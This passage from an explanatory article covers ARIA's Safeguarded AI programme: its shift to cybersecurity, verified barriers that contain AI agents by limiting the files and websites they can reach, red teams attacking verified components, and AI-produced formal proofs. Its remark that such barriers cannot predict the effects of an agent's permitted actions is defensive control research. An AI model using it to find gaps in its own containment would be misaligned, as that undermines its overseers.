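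The agency also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan wrongly assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its May 2026 thesis that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely.

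ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for some teams to build and verify components and for another team to attack those components.

Software suits this approach because the proof can be about the same code that later runs. In an earlier American programme, attackers failed to break verified components in real systems, including a helicopter. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, which a team of attackers can test. A verified barrier could also make an agent's environment smaller by limiting which files and websites the agent can reach, but it would not predict what the agent's permitted actions do outside the barrier.

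Modelling a narrow physical domain can take a lot of effort. For the programme's work on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models before identifying the most promising uses, according to ARIA. That much work is feasible for one industry, but a general-purpose agent may work in a different industry with every task.

### Cheaper proofs

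In 2024, proofs still required highly specialized work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to make them easier to produce, and it has. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages.

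The effort of proving is therefore a much weaker objection to verified shields than it was two years earlier. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would help with modelling. AI systems have improved greatly since then and can draft models, search documentation and suggest missing events. They still need observations to find out how a particular hosting company handles cancellations or how hard the wind blows at a particular site.

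In mathematics, experts agree on what the theorem states, and a computer can check every step from the axioms. A safety proof also rests on claims about the world that no proof checker can test. Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving, the result's reliability depends more on the specification and the assumptions, which people have to examine.

According to Axiom Math, the work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof checker can reveal such errors because it rejects any step that doesn't follow. The checker would still accept the water tank's proof if the real inflow were 3 litres per second, because only measuring the inflow can reveal that error.
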